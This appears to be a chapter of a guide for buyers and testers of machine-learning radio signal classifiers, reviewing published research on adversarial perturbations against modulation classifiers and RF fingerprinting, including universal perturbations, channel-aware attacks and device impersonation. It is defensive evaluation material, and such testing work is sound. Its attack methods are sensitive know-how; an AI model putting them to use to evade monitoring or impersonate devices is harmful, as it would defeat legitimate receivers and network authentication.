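Finally, the buyer lists the easiest crude way for an opponent to achieve the same goal as an adversarial attack. If lowering transmit power would work, the buyer deals with that first.

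The table gives these entries for two imaginary classifiers, and all the figures are illustrative. The first classifier belongs to a monitoring receiver that labels the modulation of each transmission in a band and sends an analyst only those on a watch list. The second is the intrusion detector from the earlier example.

| | Radio: modulation classifier | Network: intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
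| Costly error | A watch-listed transmission never reaches the analyst | An intruder copies files for weeks |
| Goal | A routine label on 90% of transmissions for a week | A benign label on 50% of malicious connections for a month; alternatively, 90,000 extra alarms in a day |
| Knowledge | Can record similar signals; weights known if a receiver is captured | Can buy the product; doesn't know this site's traffic or alarm threshold |
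| Access | Controls only its own transmitter; can't see the label | Controls the timing, size and number of its own connections; sees blocks but not alarms |
| Budget | Perturbation at most 13 dB below its own signal; the link must still work | 20 trial connections a day for 90 days; the intrusion must still work |
| Crude alternative | Lower power, added noise or a different modulation | Slower activity, or a flood of harmless connections that trip the detector |
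| Tests that follow | Crude changes first; then crafted ones, with a substitute model and with the real weights | Crude changes and floods first; then altered traffic, with and without feedback from blocking |

The 13 dB limit comes from the opponent's need to keep the message readable to its own receiver. Suppose that receiver gets the signal at an SNR of 20 dB and needs at least 12 dB to read the message. At 20 dB the noise has 1% of the signal's power, and at 12 dB the noise and perturbation together have 6.3%. That leaves 5.3% for the perturbation, a PSR of about −13 dB. If the monitoring receiver picks up the same signal at an SNR of 10 dB, the perturbation has about half the power of the noise at that receiver.

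This allowance is generous, since the aligned perturbation in the 256-input example needed a PSR of only −26 dB, a twentieth of the power allowed. The opponent's need to communicate therefore doesn't protect the classifier by itself, although signal losses during transmission may protect it. The calculation treats the perturbation as noise at the intended receiver. If that receiver knows the perturbation in advance and can subtract it, the opponent can use more power, and the buyer should test at a higher limit.

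The network entries are more likely to change. If the operator first shows alarms only to analysts and later connects the detector to automatic blocking, the opponent starts getting feedback on every attempt. The access entry is then out of date, and the operator has to repeat the tests that relied on it.

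## Testing a radio signal classifier in simulation

The simplest way to test a modulation classifier is to add perturbations in software to I/Q samples of known modulation and count how many the classifier mislabels. The tester repeats this at several perturbation strengths and plots accuracy against strength. Nothing goes over the air, so the perturbation reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker computed it. All the results below assume this exact delivery, which few real attackers could achieve.

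### The benchmark and its limits

*Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) introduced a family of public datasets, of which RML2016.10a became the standard for modulation recognition. A 2022 survey, *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition*, reported that most research on the task had used it, and it still appears in new work such as *HFEMCNet* (2026). It contains 220,000 examples, 1,000 for each of 11 modulations (eight digital, three analogue) at each of 20 SNRs from −20 to 18 dB. Each example has 128 I/Q pairs, or 256 numbers, the same number as in the earlier worked example of a linear classifier.

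O'Shea and West generated all of the signals synthetically in GNU Radio, a free signal-processing toolkit. For the digital modulations, they used the works of Shakespeare as the message, scrambled so that every symbol was equally likely. For the analogue ones, they used an episode of the podcast *Serial*. A simulated channel then added clock drift, frequency drift, fading and noise. Finally, they scaled each example to the same energy so that a classifier couldn't learn from differences in signal strength created by the simulation.

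This makes results easy to compare, but the data differ from real spectrum in ways that matter to a tester. O'Shea and West gave all the digital signals the same symbol rate, whereas a real band contains many rates. Every example belongs to one of the 11 classes, while a monitoring receiver will also pick up signals outside them. Each example has only 128 samples, which cover 16 symbols at eight samples per symbol. An example of 64-QAM, which has 64 combinations of amplitude and phase, can therefore show at most a quarter of them, so some confusion between 16-QAM and 64-QAM is likely even without an attack.

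The range of SNRs also makes a single accuracy figure for the whole set hard to interpret. In half of the examples the noise is stronger than the signal, and at −20 dB it is a hundred times stronger, so the figure mixes signals that a good classifier should recognise with signals that hardly any classifier could. The tester should report accuracy separately for each SNR, and preferably for each modulation too.

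DeepSig, which distributes the data, now offers its early datasets only for historical and educational use and recommends that engineers build their own from real signals. A buyer can use RML2016.10a to confirm that the test software reproduces known results, but should judge the classifier on recordings made with its own receivers. Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* that even a moderate mismatch in SNR or propagation between training and use can significantly reduce accuracy without an attack.

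### Stating the size of a perturbation

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, introduced the two ratios that testers use to describe a perturbation's strength. If S, N and P are the powers of the signal, the noise and the perturbation, then

PSR = P / S and PNR = P / N

Since P / N equals P / S times S / N, and multiplying ratios means adding decibels,

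PNR (dB) = PSR (dB) + SNR (dB)

When a signal is received at an SNR of 10 dB, the noise has a tenth of the signal's power. A perturbation with a PSR of −10 dB also has a tenth of the signal's power, so its PNR is −10 + 10 = 0 dB and it is as strong as the noise. At an SNR of 18 dB, the same perturbation would have a PNR of 8 dB, or about six times the noise's power. At an SNR of 0 dB, it would have a tenth of the noise's power.

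PSR measures the perturbation's power as a fraction of the transmitter's, while PNR compares it with the interference that the receiver already has to tolerate.

Each example in the benchmark is stored as signal plus noise, scaled to a fixed energy. A tester can therefore easily make the mistake of dividing the perturbation's energy by the example's energy, which gives the ratio of perturbation power to signal-plus-noise power, P / (S + N), instead of P / S. The two ratios differ by only 0.4 dB at an SNR of 10 dB, but by 3 dB at 0 dB and about 20 dB at −20 dB. A test report should state whether it used S or S + N.

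### Sadeghi and Larsson's attacks

Sadeghi and Larsson attacked VT-CNN2, the small convolutional network published with the benchmark. A convolutional network slides short learned filters along its input. They trained VT-CNN2 on half of the examples and tested on the other half.

Sadeghi and Larsson began with the strongest attacker, who knows the classifier's weights and the exact received samples. The ordinary one-step attack uses its whole power budget even when less would work. They looked instead for the smallest perturbation that would change the label. For each wrong label, their method computes the gradient that leads towards that label, then uses bisection to find how far the input has to move along it. Each round tries the midpoint of the remaining range and keeps the half in which the label changes. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. The method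 then chooses the wrong label that needed the least power.

Each search follows a straight line, but a curved path might reach a wrong label with less power. Bisection also assumes that once the label changes, it stays changed further along the line, which isn't always true of a neural network.

Even so, a perturbation about as strong as the noise caused 100% misclassification at all three SNRs plotted. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced accuracy considerably. Training had made the network robust to noise of that power, but not to a perturbation in the direction of its own gradient.

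#### One waveform for every signal

This attacker has to know the received samples in advance, including the random noise in the receiver, which nobody outside it can know. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore built a universal perturbation. They took a random set of inputs, computed the gradient for each and scaled every gradient to length one. Then they looked for a direction that the gradients had in common. This is the first principal component, the unit vector v that maximises

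(n₁ · v)² + (n₂ · v)² + … + (n_N · v)²

where n₁ to n_N are the scaled gradients. Multiplying v by the permitted size gives the perturbation. Because the terms are squared, v and −v score equally well, although one of them may push the classifier's scores the wrong way. A tester who repeats the method should try both signs.

The calculation took 0.3 seconds with 50 inputs on a consumer graphics card. An earlier method, designed for images, took 20.5 to 30.5 seconds and fooled the classifier less often. At a PSR of −10 dB, the new perturbation halved accuracy. If the SNR is 10 dB, as it was in the timing runs, that perturbation is as strong as the noise. At that level, the input-specific attack made the classifier mislabel every example. The gap between the two attacks is roughly how much effectiveness the attacker loses by not knowing the signal.

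Sadeghi and Larsson also compared the universal perturbation with Gaussian noise jamming of equal power and found that the perturbation was significantly more damaging. Every robustness test needs this control, because without it the tester can't tell whether a classifier has a weakness that an attacker can exploit or simply performs poorly in noise.

#### A substitute model and a random delay

The attack still assumed that the attacker knows the weights and can align the perturbation with the signal sample by sample. Sadeghi and Larsson removed the first assumption by computing a universal perturbation for a substitute, a fully connected network with a very different structure, and using it against VT-CNN2. They removed the second by shifting the perturbation by a random number of samples, wrapping the end around to the beginning. The shifted perturbation from the substitute was about as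 effective as the white-box one.

The circular shift represents an attacker who transmits the same 128-sample waveform repeatedly. Wherever the receiver's window begins, it contains some circular shift of that waveform. The substitute model is less realistic, because an attacker who trains it on the benchmark has the same data as the defender. A real opponent would have to record its own signals, and the result doesn't show how much accuracy it would lose by doing so.

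### How large is the advantage over noise?

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, quantified the comparison with noise. They trained a similar network on the same benchmark and added one-step perturbations directly to its input. At a PSR of −10 dB, accuracy fell below the level of random guessing, about 9% with 11 classes. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, or about six times as much, to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

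That is far less than the 24 dB in the worked example, where the classifier was exactly linear. But a sixfold reduction in transmit power is still large for an attacker with a small transmitter. The crafted perturbation also remained more damaging than noise even at −30 dB.

The worked example also implied that the attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs. Flowers and colleagues tested this by training three copies of one network on their own dataset, with inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the 512-sample network was the most accurate. Once the perturbation exceeded −55 dB, about a three-hundred-thousandth of the signal's power, the 256-sample network was more accurate than the 512-sample one. Above −15 dB the order was completely reversed, with the 128-sample network the most accurate. A designer who lengthens the input to improve accuracy in noise may therefore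 reduce accuracy under attack, and tests without an attack will not show this loss.

In tests on single examples, a 16-QAM signal changed label when the perturbation reached about −30 dB, while a BPSK signal, which uses only two phases, kept its correct label until about −15 dB. At the highest powers, the network classified the 16-QAM signal as 64-QAM by only a narrow margin, so adding power no longer helped the attacker. A tester should therefore try a range of strengths up to the perturbation budget, because the maximum may not be the worst case.

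### Bit errors instead of invisibility

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually require that a person not notice the change. This is reasonable for photographs, since people decide what the correct label is. But nobody looks at I/Q samples. For radio signals, Sadeghi and Larsson proposed counting a perturbation as imperceptible, or nearly so, if it is no stronger than the noise.

This rule can underestimate or overestimate the harm a perturbation does to the link. If the perturbation acts like noise at the intended receiver, one as strong as the existing noise doubles the total noise power and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 3 dB. A link with less than 3 dB to spare will then fail even though the perturbation is "imperceptible". A robust link can tolerate perturbations much stronger than the noise. The sender cares whether the message gets through, so Flowers and colleagues measured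 the bit error rate, the share of bits that the intended receiver decodes wrongly.

A perturbation can enter in three places. With direct access, the attacker changes the samples inside the eavesdropper's own equipment, so the intended receiver never sees the change. In self-protection, the sender adds the perturbation to its own transmission, so it reaches both the eavesdropper and the intended receiver. In the third case, a separate transmitter sends the perturbation to provide cover for the sender. Bit errors matter most in self-protection, because a sender that perturbs its signal too strongly corrupts its own message.

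To test that case, Flowers and colleagues generated signals from random bits, added one-step perturbations, and passed them through simulated noise. They measured the classifier's accuracy and a demodulator's bit error rate. The demodulator had perfect timing, which favours the sender. The table gives their results for three modulations, with power increases relative to an unperturbed signal at an SNR of 10 dB.

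| Sender's modulation | PSR | Eavesdropper's accuracy | Effect on the sender's own link |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −8 dB | Near 0% at high SNR, 20% at 10 dB | About 2 dB more power for the same bit error rate |
| BPSK | −4 dB | About 0% | About 4 dB more power; no noticeable effect above 15 dB SNR |
| 8PSK (eight phases) | −8 dB or stronger | Below 20% | Bit errors even without noise, so the link needs error correction |
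| 16-QAM | −4 dB | No benefit at a given bit error rate | About 16% of bits wrong even without noise |

For QPSK, the sender needed 4 dB more power, or two and a half times as much, to push the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% without increasing its own bit error rate.

The BPSK result at a PSR of −4 dB shows that invisibility is a poor guide to how much a perturbation harms the intended receiver. At an SNR of 15 dB, the perturbation is 11 dB stronger than the noise, yet it barely affects the intended receiver. A visibility test like those used for images would have excluded it as too obvious. With 16-QAM, however, the same PSR harms the sender more than the eavesdropper.

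A buyer therefore needs a separate power budget for each modulation. The −13 dB limit in the earlier table of attackers was calculated for a link with an SNR of 20 dB that needed 12 dB to work. The same calculation would allow about −7 dB for a more robust modulation that needed only 7 dB, and about −22 dB for a dense one that needed 18 dB. The opponent can choose the modulation, so the test should include the robust ones at their higher budgets.

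#### What 20% accuracy means

These accuracies are for single windows of 128 samples, and a real transmission contains many windows. If the classifier is right on 20% of them and its errors are spread evenly over the ten other classes, each wrong label appears on only 8% of windows, so choosing the most common label over a long transmission still gives the right answer. If the errors all fall on one class, that label appears on 80% of windows and is chosen instead.

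Errors within a modulation family seem more likely than errors across families. When Flowers and colleagues increased the perturbation on a BPSK signal, the network mislabelled it as denser modulations of the same family, not as, say, an analogue broadcast. A test report should show which wrong labels appeared and how often, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error. The difference can also affect the mission. A receiver that forwards only BPSK loses the signal whatever the wrong label is, but one that forwards the whole family would still catch a signal mislabelled within it.

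### Hiding a transmission from an eavesdropper

In *Communication without Interception*, Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019) reason that an intruder who can't identify a signal's modulation is unlikely to decode the message or to jam it with a signal designed for that modulation. Their sender therefore perturbs its signal to stop the intruder from identifying the modulation. The intended receiver doesn't know about the perturbation and decodes as usual, with the help of an error-correcting code.

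The perturbation had about 7% of the energy of each 128-symbol block, a PSR of −11.5 dB. Hameed and colleagues then scaled the perturbed signal back to the original power limit, so the perturbation used power that would otherwise have gone to the signal. Without a perturbation, the intruder's network identified the modulation almost 90% of the time at high SNR. Random noise of the same size barely reduced that accuracy, but the crafted perturbation began to work at an SNR of about −5 dB and became more effective as the SNR rose. Below −5 dB, channel noise alone already caused the intruder's network to make errors.

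The sender can't know the noise at the intruder's receiver, so its perturbation loses some of its effect. Hameed and colleagues measured this loss by comparison with an idealised sender that could add its perturbation after the noise. The gap narrowed as the SNR rose. An intruder close to the transmitter, which receives a clearer signal, is therefore easier to fool than a distant one. They also crafted perturbations using a separately trained network with the same architecture as the intruder's. These worked about as well as the white-box perturbations at medium SNR but less well at high SNR.

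The effect on bit errors again depended on the modulation. For 64-QAM, the bit error rate at high SNR rose by orders of magnitude. Hameed and colleagues therefore tried two versions of the search that account for bit errors. One subtracts a penalty for expected bit errors from the quantity that the sender maximises, and the other moves only in directions that leave the bit error rate roughly unchanged. At SNRs of 12 dB and above, both hid the modulation about as well as the basic method. They also caused significantly fewer bit errors than the basic method, provided the penalty in the first version was large enough, but still many more than ordinary 64-QAM.

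A tester should look for attacks that fool the classifier and keep the opponent's own link working. A tester who runs only a standard attack might find that it wrecks the link and dismiss the threat, but an opponent who pursues both goals together may do better.

The perturbations also fooled a decision tree, an older kind of classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no rules to features chosen by experts. Replacing the neural network with one would therefore not remove the problem.

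#### Protection for one side, threat to the other

Hameed and colleagues call their method a defence and treat the eavesdropper as the adversary. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which opponents perturb their transmissions to stop "allied forces" from identifying the modulation, and the defence is a classifier that identifies it anyway. Flowers and colleagues present the case for both uses without taking a side.

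The mathematics is the same for a sender and for the operator of a monitoring receiver, but they need different evidence. A sender who relies on the perturbation has to know that it will work on nearly every transmission, against a classifier the sender has probably never seen. The operator has to know how bad the worst case could be, so white-box results are useful to the operator, but they may give the sender false confidence.

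If an armed force perturbs its radio signals to hide them from an enemy's classifier, its own monitoring receivers may misread them too, because perturbations transfer between models. An analyst may then mistake a friendly radio for an unfamiliar one. The force should test its classifiers on its own perturbed transmissions before it fields either the radios or the classifiers.

### Newer networks and newer data

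Since VT-CNN2, a small network from 2016, the field has moved to recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, transformers, which weigh every part of it against every other, and hybrids, as Huang and colleagues describe. The 2025 work on "allied forces" reports that projected gradient descent also fools a transformer-based classifier, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to VT-CNN2. Owfi and colleagues still list vulnerability to attack among the obstacles to practical use, and their attacks include Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation.

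The data have improved too. RML2018.01A has 24 modulations and more than 2.5 million examples of 1,024 samples each, at SNRs up to 30 dB. It includes over-the-air recordings, though the 2022 survey notes that they come from a relatively good laboratory environment. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Joint Wireless Signal Enhancement and Recognition* (2025) uses RML22, which updates the 2016 benchmark with more realistic signal parameters. Version 2.0 of TorchSig, an open-source generator of synthetic signals, added effects that imitate radio hardware, according to *TorchSig GRCon2025* (2025).

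Modern classifiers can still be vulnerable to adversarial attack even when they label clean, strong signals perfectly. In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) trained a modern convolutional network on TorchSig signals of 1,024 samples in six classes. The network labelled every clean test signal correctly, but its accuracy fell to about 33% under a white-box projected gradient descent attack that could change each I or Q value by at most 0.1. Random guessing would give 17%.

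Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, used the RML2018.01A dataset at an SNR of 10 dB. Even a classifier they had trained on adversarial examples fell to about 30% accuracy under a kind of attack not included in its training.

These percentages don't show whether newer classifiers are better or worse than VT-CNN2, because the tests differ in the number of classes, the SNRs, the attacks and the way they state the budget. A limit of 0.1 on each value can't be converted to decibels without the signal's scale. If an average I/Q pair has a power of 1, changing both values by 0.1 makes a perturbation with a power of 0.02, a PSR of −17 dB. If the average power is 0.1, the same change has a PSR of −7 dB, ten times as strong relative to the signal. A buyer comparing two products should have both tested on the same signals at the same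 PSR.

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic also give a reason to take direct access more seriously than Flowers and colleagues did in 2019. In Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from several vendors' components, I/Q data may travel between components or be stored before a model processes them. Someone who breaks into that path can change the samples without transmitting anything. No intended receiver has to decode the altered copy, so the bit error rate does not limit the attacker. The attack's success depends instead on whether anyone checks that the data are unchanged.

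In future, classifiers may also be built on a shared model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) discusses large models that are trained once and could then support communication, sensing, localisation and network management. It ranks adversarial robustness among their most important challenges. A modulation test would cover only one of such a model's functions.

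### How far a simulated result goes

A failure in simulation proves that some perturbation of the stated size makes the classifier mislabel the signal, provided the perturbed signal arrives intact. Bit error measurements, if the tester took them, also show whether the opponent's message could survive. If the tester made the perturbation using a substitute model, the failure shows that the opponent didn't need the classifier's weights, at least when the opponent had similar training data.

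A simulated test shows the worst case only if the real attacker has the same power budget and the tester has found the best possible perturbation. An attacker with a stronger transmitter can exceed the budget, and a classifier that passes may still fail against a more effective perturbation than the tester tried. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), which concerns systems that detect people's activity from changes in Wi-Fi signals, describes perturbation in the digital domain as a strict upper bound on the disruption an attacker could cause, but this holds only under those two conditions.

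This kind of simulation leaves out the effects of fading, timing errors and radio hardware on the perturbation before it reaches the classifier. It also doesn't show whether an opponent could collect the data needed to train a good substitute model. These gaps mostly make the attacker look stronger than it is, so simulation is a reasonable first filter. If a thorough white-box search with a large perturbation budget does little harm, the buyer can use the radio test time for something else. If it does a lot of harm, as it has with most undefended classifiers so far, the buyer needs a test through a real or realistic channel to find out how much of that harm an opponent could cause from a distance.

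## Testing whether an attack survives a real radio channel

An attacker outside the receiver has to send the perturbation through the air. The channel weakens it, delays it and shifts its phase, usually by amounts the attacker doesn't know. If the perturbation no longer lines up with the classifier's weights when it arrives, it loses its advantage over noise.

### The received signal

Suppose a transmitter sends the samples x while a separate attacker sends the perturbation δ. The receiver gets

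r = Hₜ x + Hₐ δ + n

where Hₜ is the channel from the transmitter, Hₐ is the channel from the attacker and n is noise. In a simple model, each channel multiplies every sample by a complex number. The size of that number is the change in amplitude, and its angle is the change in phase. Adding a perturbation directly to the classifier's input amounts to setting Hₐ to 1.

Suppose a classifier's score for two samples is the I value of the first minus the I value of the second. To raise the score, the attacker sends a perturbation with an I value of 0.1 for the first sample and −0.1 for the second. If the channel leaves the perturbation unchanged, the score rises by 0.2, the most that any perturbation of that energy can achieve.

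| On the way | First sample (I, Q) | Second sample (I, Q) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1, 0 | −0.1, 0 | +0.2 |
| Phase turns by 60° | 0.05, 0.087 | −0.05, −0.087 | +0.1 |
| Phase turns by 90° | 0, 0.1 | 0, −0.1 | 0 |
| Phase turns by 180° | −0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0 | −0.2 |
| Arrives one sample late | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | −0.1 |

The delay does so much damage here because the two weights have opposite signs. If the weights changed slowly from sample to sample, a short delay would matter less.

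If the phase of every sample turns by the same angle θ, the score changes by 0.2 cos θ. This change averages to zero over all angles, but for a third of them the attack keeps at least half its strength. If each sample turns by its own random angle, the typical change is 0.1, the same as for random noise of equal energy. In the earlier example with 128 I/Q pairs, separate random angles would cut the effect to about a sixteenth of its original size, again the same as for random noise.

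How fast the channel changes determines which case applies. At a million samples a second, 128 samples last 0.128 milliseconds. In that time a person walking with a 2.4 GHz radio moves about a thousandth of a wavelength, so the channel barely changes. A frequency mismatch between the two radios matters more, because a 1 kHz error rotates the phase by 46° over the 128 samples. A real attacker in this setting would therefore face one unknown phase angle with some drift, which is much easier to handle than 128 unrelated angles.

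The problem is smaller still for a sender who adds the perturbation to its own signal. Both parts then travel through the same channel:

r = Hₜ (x + δ) + n

When a sender adds the perturbation to its own signal, any delay or rotation affects both together, and the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) stays the same. The sender still can't predict exactly how the channel will distort the combined signal. But a monitoring receiver's targets may disguise their own transmissions in this way, so evidence that a separate attacker's perturbations are fragile gives the receiver's operator little reassurance.

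### How much the attacker has to know

In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues simulated a separate attacker against VT-CNN2, the benchmark network from the previous section, at an SNR of 10 dB. The attacker's channel included fading, obstacles and loss of power with distance. A low-power perturbation designed without accounting for that channel did hardly any harm.

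An attacker who knows the channel can compensate for it. Kim and colleagues did this by multiplying each perturbation sample by the complex conjugate of its channel value, which has the same size and the opposite angle. The angles cancel on arrival, and most of the power goes where the channel is strong. This works better than dividing each sample by its channel value, which puts most of the power where the channel is weakest. Suppose the channel passes one sample at full amplitude and another at a tenth, and the classifier gives both equal weight. For the same transmitted energy, the conjugate method then moves the classifier's score about five times as far as division.

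They then took away the attacker's knowledge step by step.

| Channel | Signal at the receiver | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | Exact | Large loss of accuracy |
| Exact | 40 earlier recordings | Exact | Strongest of the attacks with limited knowledge |
| Distribution only | Exact | Exact | Clearly weaker |
| Distribution only | Earlier recordings | Same design, different weights | Similar to knowing only the channel's distribution |
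| Distribution only | Earlier recordings | One extra layer | At high power, about the same as ignoring the channel |

Knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the signal did. A radio path affects signals equally in both directions, so an attacker can measure the channel by listening to a receiver that also transmits on the same frequency. A monitoring receiver that never transmits therefore has an advantage, because the attacker has no signal from it to measure.

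A perturbation designed for one receiver also had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. Kim and colleagues fooled both with a single transmission, but only by designing it for both channels. An operator with two receivers some distance apart can compare their labels and treat disagreement as a possible sign of an attack. In all these attacks, the perturbation was assumed to arrive synchronised with the signal.

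### When the attacker misjudges the distance

Sinha and Soysal, in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, repeated the conjugate attack on the same classifier and data, again at 10 dB. Their attacker with statistical knowledge knew the distribution of the fading but had to guess how much power the signal would lose. The attacker assumed a distance of 10 units and a path-loss exponent of 2.7, so received power is inversely proportional to distance to the power 2.7. With this exponent, a tenfold increase in distance reduces received power by 27 dB.

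The table compares the power needed for the perturbation to arrive as strong as the noise with the power this attacker sent.

| Real distance | Power needed | Power sent | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24 dB | 4 dB | 28 dB too much |
| 4 | −7 dB | 4 dB | 11 dB too much |
| 10 | 4 dB | 4 dB | None |
| 64 | 26 dB | 4 dB | 22 dB too little |
| 100 | 30 dB | 4 dB | 26 dB too little |

At 100 units, the perturbation arrives with about 1/400 of the intended power. At PNRs of 0 dB and below, the attack failed when the real distance was 20 or 100 units, or when the exponent was 4. An attacker who overestimated the loss succeeded, but with a signal that was much easier to notice.

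The two papers agree that the attack works when the attacker knows the exact channel, but they differ on an attacker who knows the channel's distribution but not the exact channel. Kim and colleagues assume this attacker also knows the distance and path loss, whereas Sinha and Soysal allow for errors in both. Sinha and Soysal's attacker with exact knowledge could raise its power as far as necessary, and it needed 400 times as much power at a distance of 100 units as at 10. The "not robust" in their title therefore applies to an attacker with imperfect knowledge or a limited transmitter.

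An attacker can make up for distance by transmitting at higher power if nobody is checking for the excess. To count path loss as protection, an operator has to monitor received power and specify the strongest transmitter an opponent could bring within range.

Both papers also model the channel with a separate fading value for each sample. If these values are unrelated, an attacker with only statistical knowledge of the channel faces the worst case in the two-sample example, and one with exact knowledge must know 128 different values. Both attackers would have an easier task if the channel changed slowly. A tester should measure how fast the channel changes at the intended site before relying on either result.

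### Perturbations that tolerate an unknown phase

Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues assumed in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021) that the attacker knows neither the signal nor the phase at which the perturbation will arrive. They trained a second neural network to generate universal perturbations, and shifted the phase of each one by a random amount during training so that the network would learn to produce waveforms that work at many phases.

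A waveform cannot raise a purely linear score at every angle, because if it raises the score at one angle, turning it by 180° lowers the score by the same amount. But a modulation classifier has many classes, so an attacker who accepts any wrong label can succeed at opposite angles by pushing the signal towards a different wrong class at each.

The generator can also send a different waveform each time. A defender can estimate a single repeated waveform from known test signals and subtract it. In tests of that defence with PSRs between −20 and −10 dB, the single universal perturbation reduced accuracy only from 69% to 67%, while the generator reduced it to 23%. Without a defence, the two attacks performed about equally well. The generator lost only a little effectiveness when Bahramali and colleagues trained it on a substitute classifier.

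They acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on simulation. They rotated the whole waveform by a single phase angle and defined the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) at the receiver, so the attacker never had to compensate for an unknown distance. Still, an unknown phase alone is clearly not enough to protect a classifier, and a simulated test should include perturbations trained on random phases.

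### Late and intermittent perturbations

In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) isolated the effect of timing. They attacked modulation classifiers and classifiers that identify whether a signal is Wi-Fi, LTE or 5G, as a radio sharing a band might need to do. The signals were simulated waveforms of 512 I/Q pairs at an SNR of 15 dB. The channels added noise but no fading, so the perturbation's phase stayed intact.

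Without an attack, a recurrent network identified about 91% of the signals correctly. The table gives its accuracy under the one-step attack. Random guessing among the three classes would be correct 33% of the time.

| What the attacker knows | PSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −24 dB | 62% |
| Everything | −18 dB | 44% |
| Everything | −15 dB | 29% |
| Everything | −12 dB | 13% |
| All but the weights | −12 dB | 20% |
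| The order and types of layers, but not their sizes | −12 dB | 35% |
| That the network is recurrent, but not its structure | −12 dB | 36% |
| Nothing about the network | −12 dB | 48% |

A one-sample shift weakened the attack considerably, and larger shifts kept weakening it up to about 100 samples. Even at that point, it did more harm than noise of equal power. On the modulation benchmark, the weakest perturbation shown did no more harm than noise once it was misaligned by more than ten samples, but stronger ones kept some of their advantage.

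Staying within one sample is harder at higher sampling rates. At 20 million samples a second, a radio wave travels 15 metres in one sample, so the attacker has to know the path lengths and its own processing delay very accurately. At a million samples a second, the wave travels 300 metres. Classifiers of narrowband signals therefore get less protection from the attacker's timing errors.

An attacker may also transmit only part of the time to avoid detection. Against the protocol classifiers, leaving out fewer than 50 of the perturbation's 512 samples made little difference, and a perturbation missing 300 samples still did more harm than noise. A monitor that looks for continuous interference could miss such an attack.

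### Radio fingerprinting

An impersonator who fools a fingerprinting system can enter a network as an authorised device, or make an analyst log one transmitter as another. If the network also checks a cryptographic key, the impersonator still needs the key. Making the system report any wrong identity, rather than a particular one, is easier and can be enough to lock out a legitimate device.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (December 2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested systems that identify individual LoRa transmitters, which are low-power radios used for sensors. They recorded 20 devices, in two groups of ten, with a software-defined radio two metres away. A white-box attack with a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −30 dB reduced one network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. Impersonating a chosen device took more power.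 The network labelled 21% of packets as coming from the chosen device at −30 dB, 72% at −25 dB and 99% at −5 dB, where the perturbation has about a third of the signal's power.

The most realistic attacker built a universal perturbation using other devices and a different type of network. To synchronise, it had to listen to the first two of the eight identical symbols that open each packet. It then waited up to another millisecond, about the length of one symbol, so the perturbation still covered at least five of the eight. At a PSR of −18 dB, the classifier misidentified 81.7% of packets. The maximum for this kind of attack is about 90%, because a strong universal perturbation makes every packet look like it came from the same device, and packets that really did come from that device are still identified correctly.

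Ma and colleagues used signals from real transmitters but never sent the attack over the air. They added the perturbation digitally to a processed spectrogram, a picture of the signal's power across time and frequency, and they describe this digital attack as the worst case. The spectrogram of two overlapping signals isn't the sum of their separate spectrograms, so it remains unclear whether any transmitted waveform could produce the same change. The 81.7% figure gives a buyer reason to run a radio test, but it isn't an estimate of the risk in the field.

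#### Impersonation with real transmitters

Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) transmitted their attack in *Replicating the Signature*. Their method estimates the target device's hardware imperfections from a recording and builds a complete new signal that contains them, so the attacker has no other signal to synchronise with. The channel changes the forged signal much as it would change a genuine one, and a good fingerprinting system already has to tolerate those changes.

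The researchers used 31 Bluetooth devices, one software-defined radio as the legitimate receiver, and another as the attacker. They sent the forged signals through a cable, across 1.5 metres with a clear path, across 1.5 metres with a large metal reflector in between, and across seven metres in a room with many reflections. They describe the attacks as "highly effective even under severe access constraints".

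With 12 devices enrolled, more than 97% of the forged signals passed as the chosen device when fed directly to the classifier. With all 31 enrolled, the rate fell to between 40% and 50%, because more devices had similar imperfections, compared with 3% for random guessing. Adding a conventional perturbation to a signal succeeded only 63% of the time with 12 devices, even with full access to the classifier, and corrupted almost 15% of the bits. Testing only added perturbations would therefore miss the more dangerous attack.

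An impersonation attack that succeeds in simulation may not succeed on unfamiliar equipment. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, a 2025 paper, reports more than 95% success across simulated channels. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui rebuilt that attack, it worked very well if the attacker had full access to the victim's receiver and classifier, but badly without access to the classifier.

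*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) examines a cruder attack, in which the attacker records a legitimate device and replays the recording. The attack had an untargeted success rate of 95.96%, but this was measured on the attacker's own recordings. A retransmitted copy would also carry the imperfections of the attacker's transmitter and the effects of another channel.

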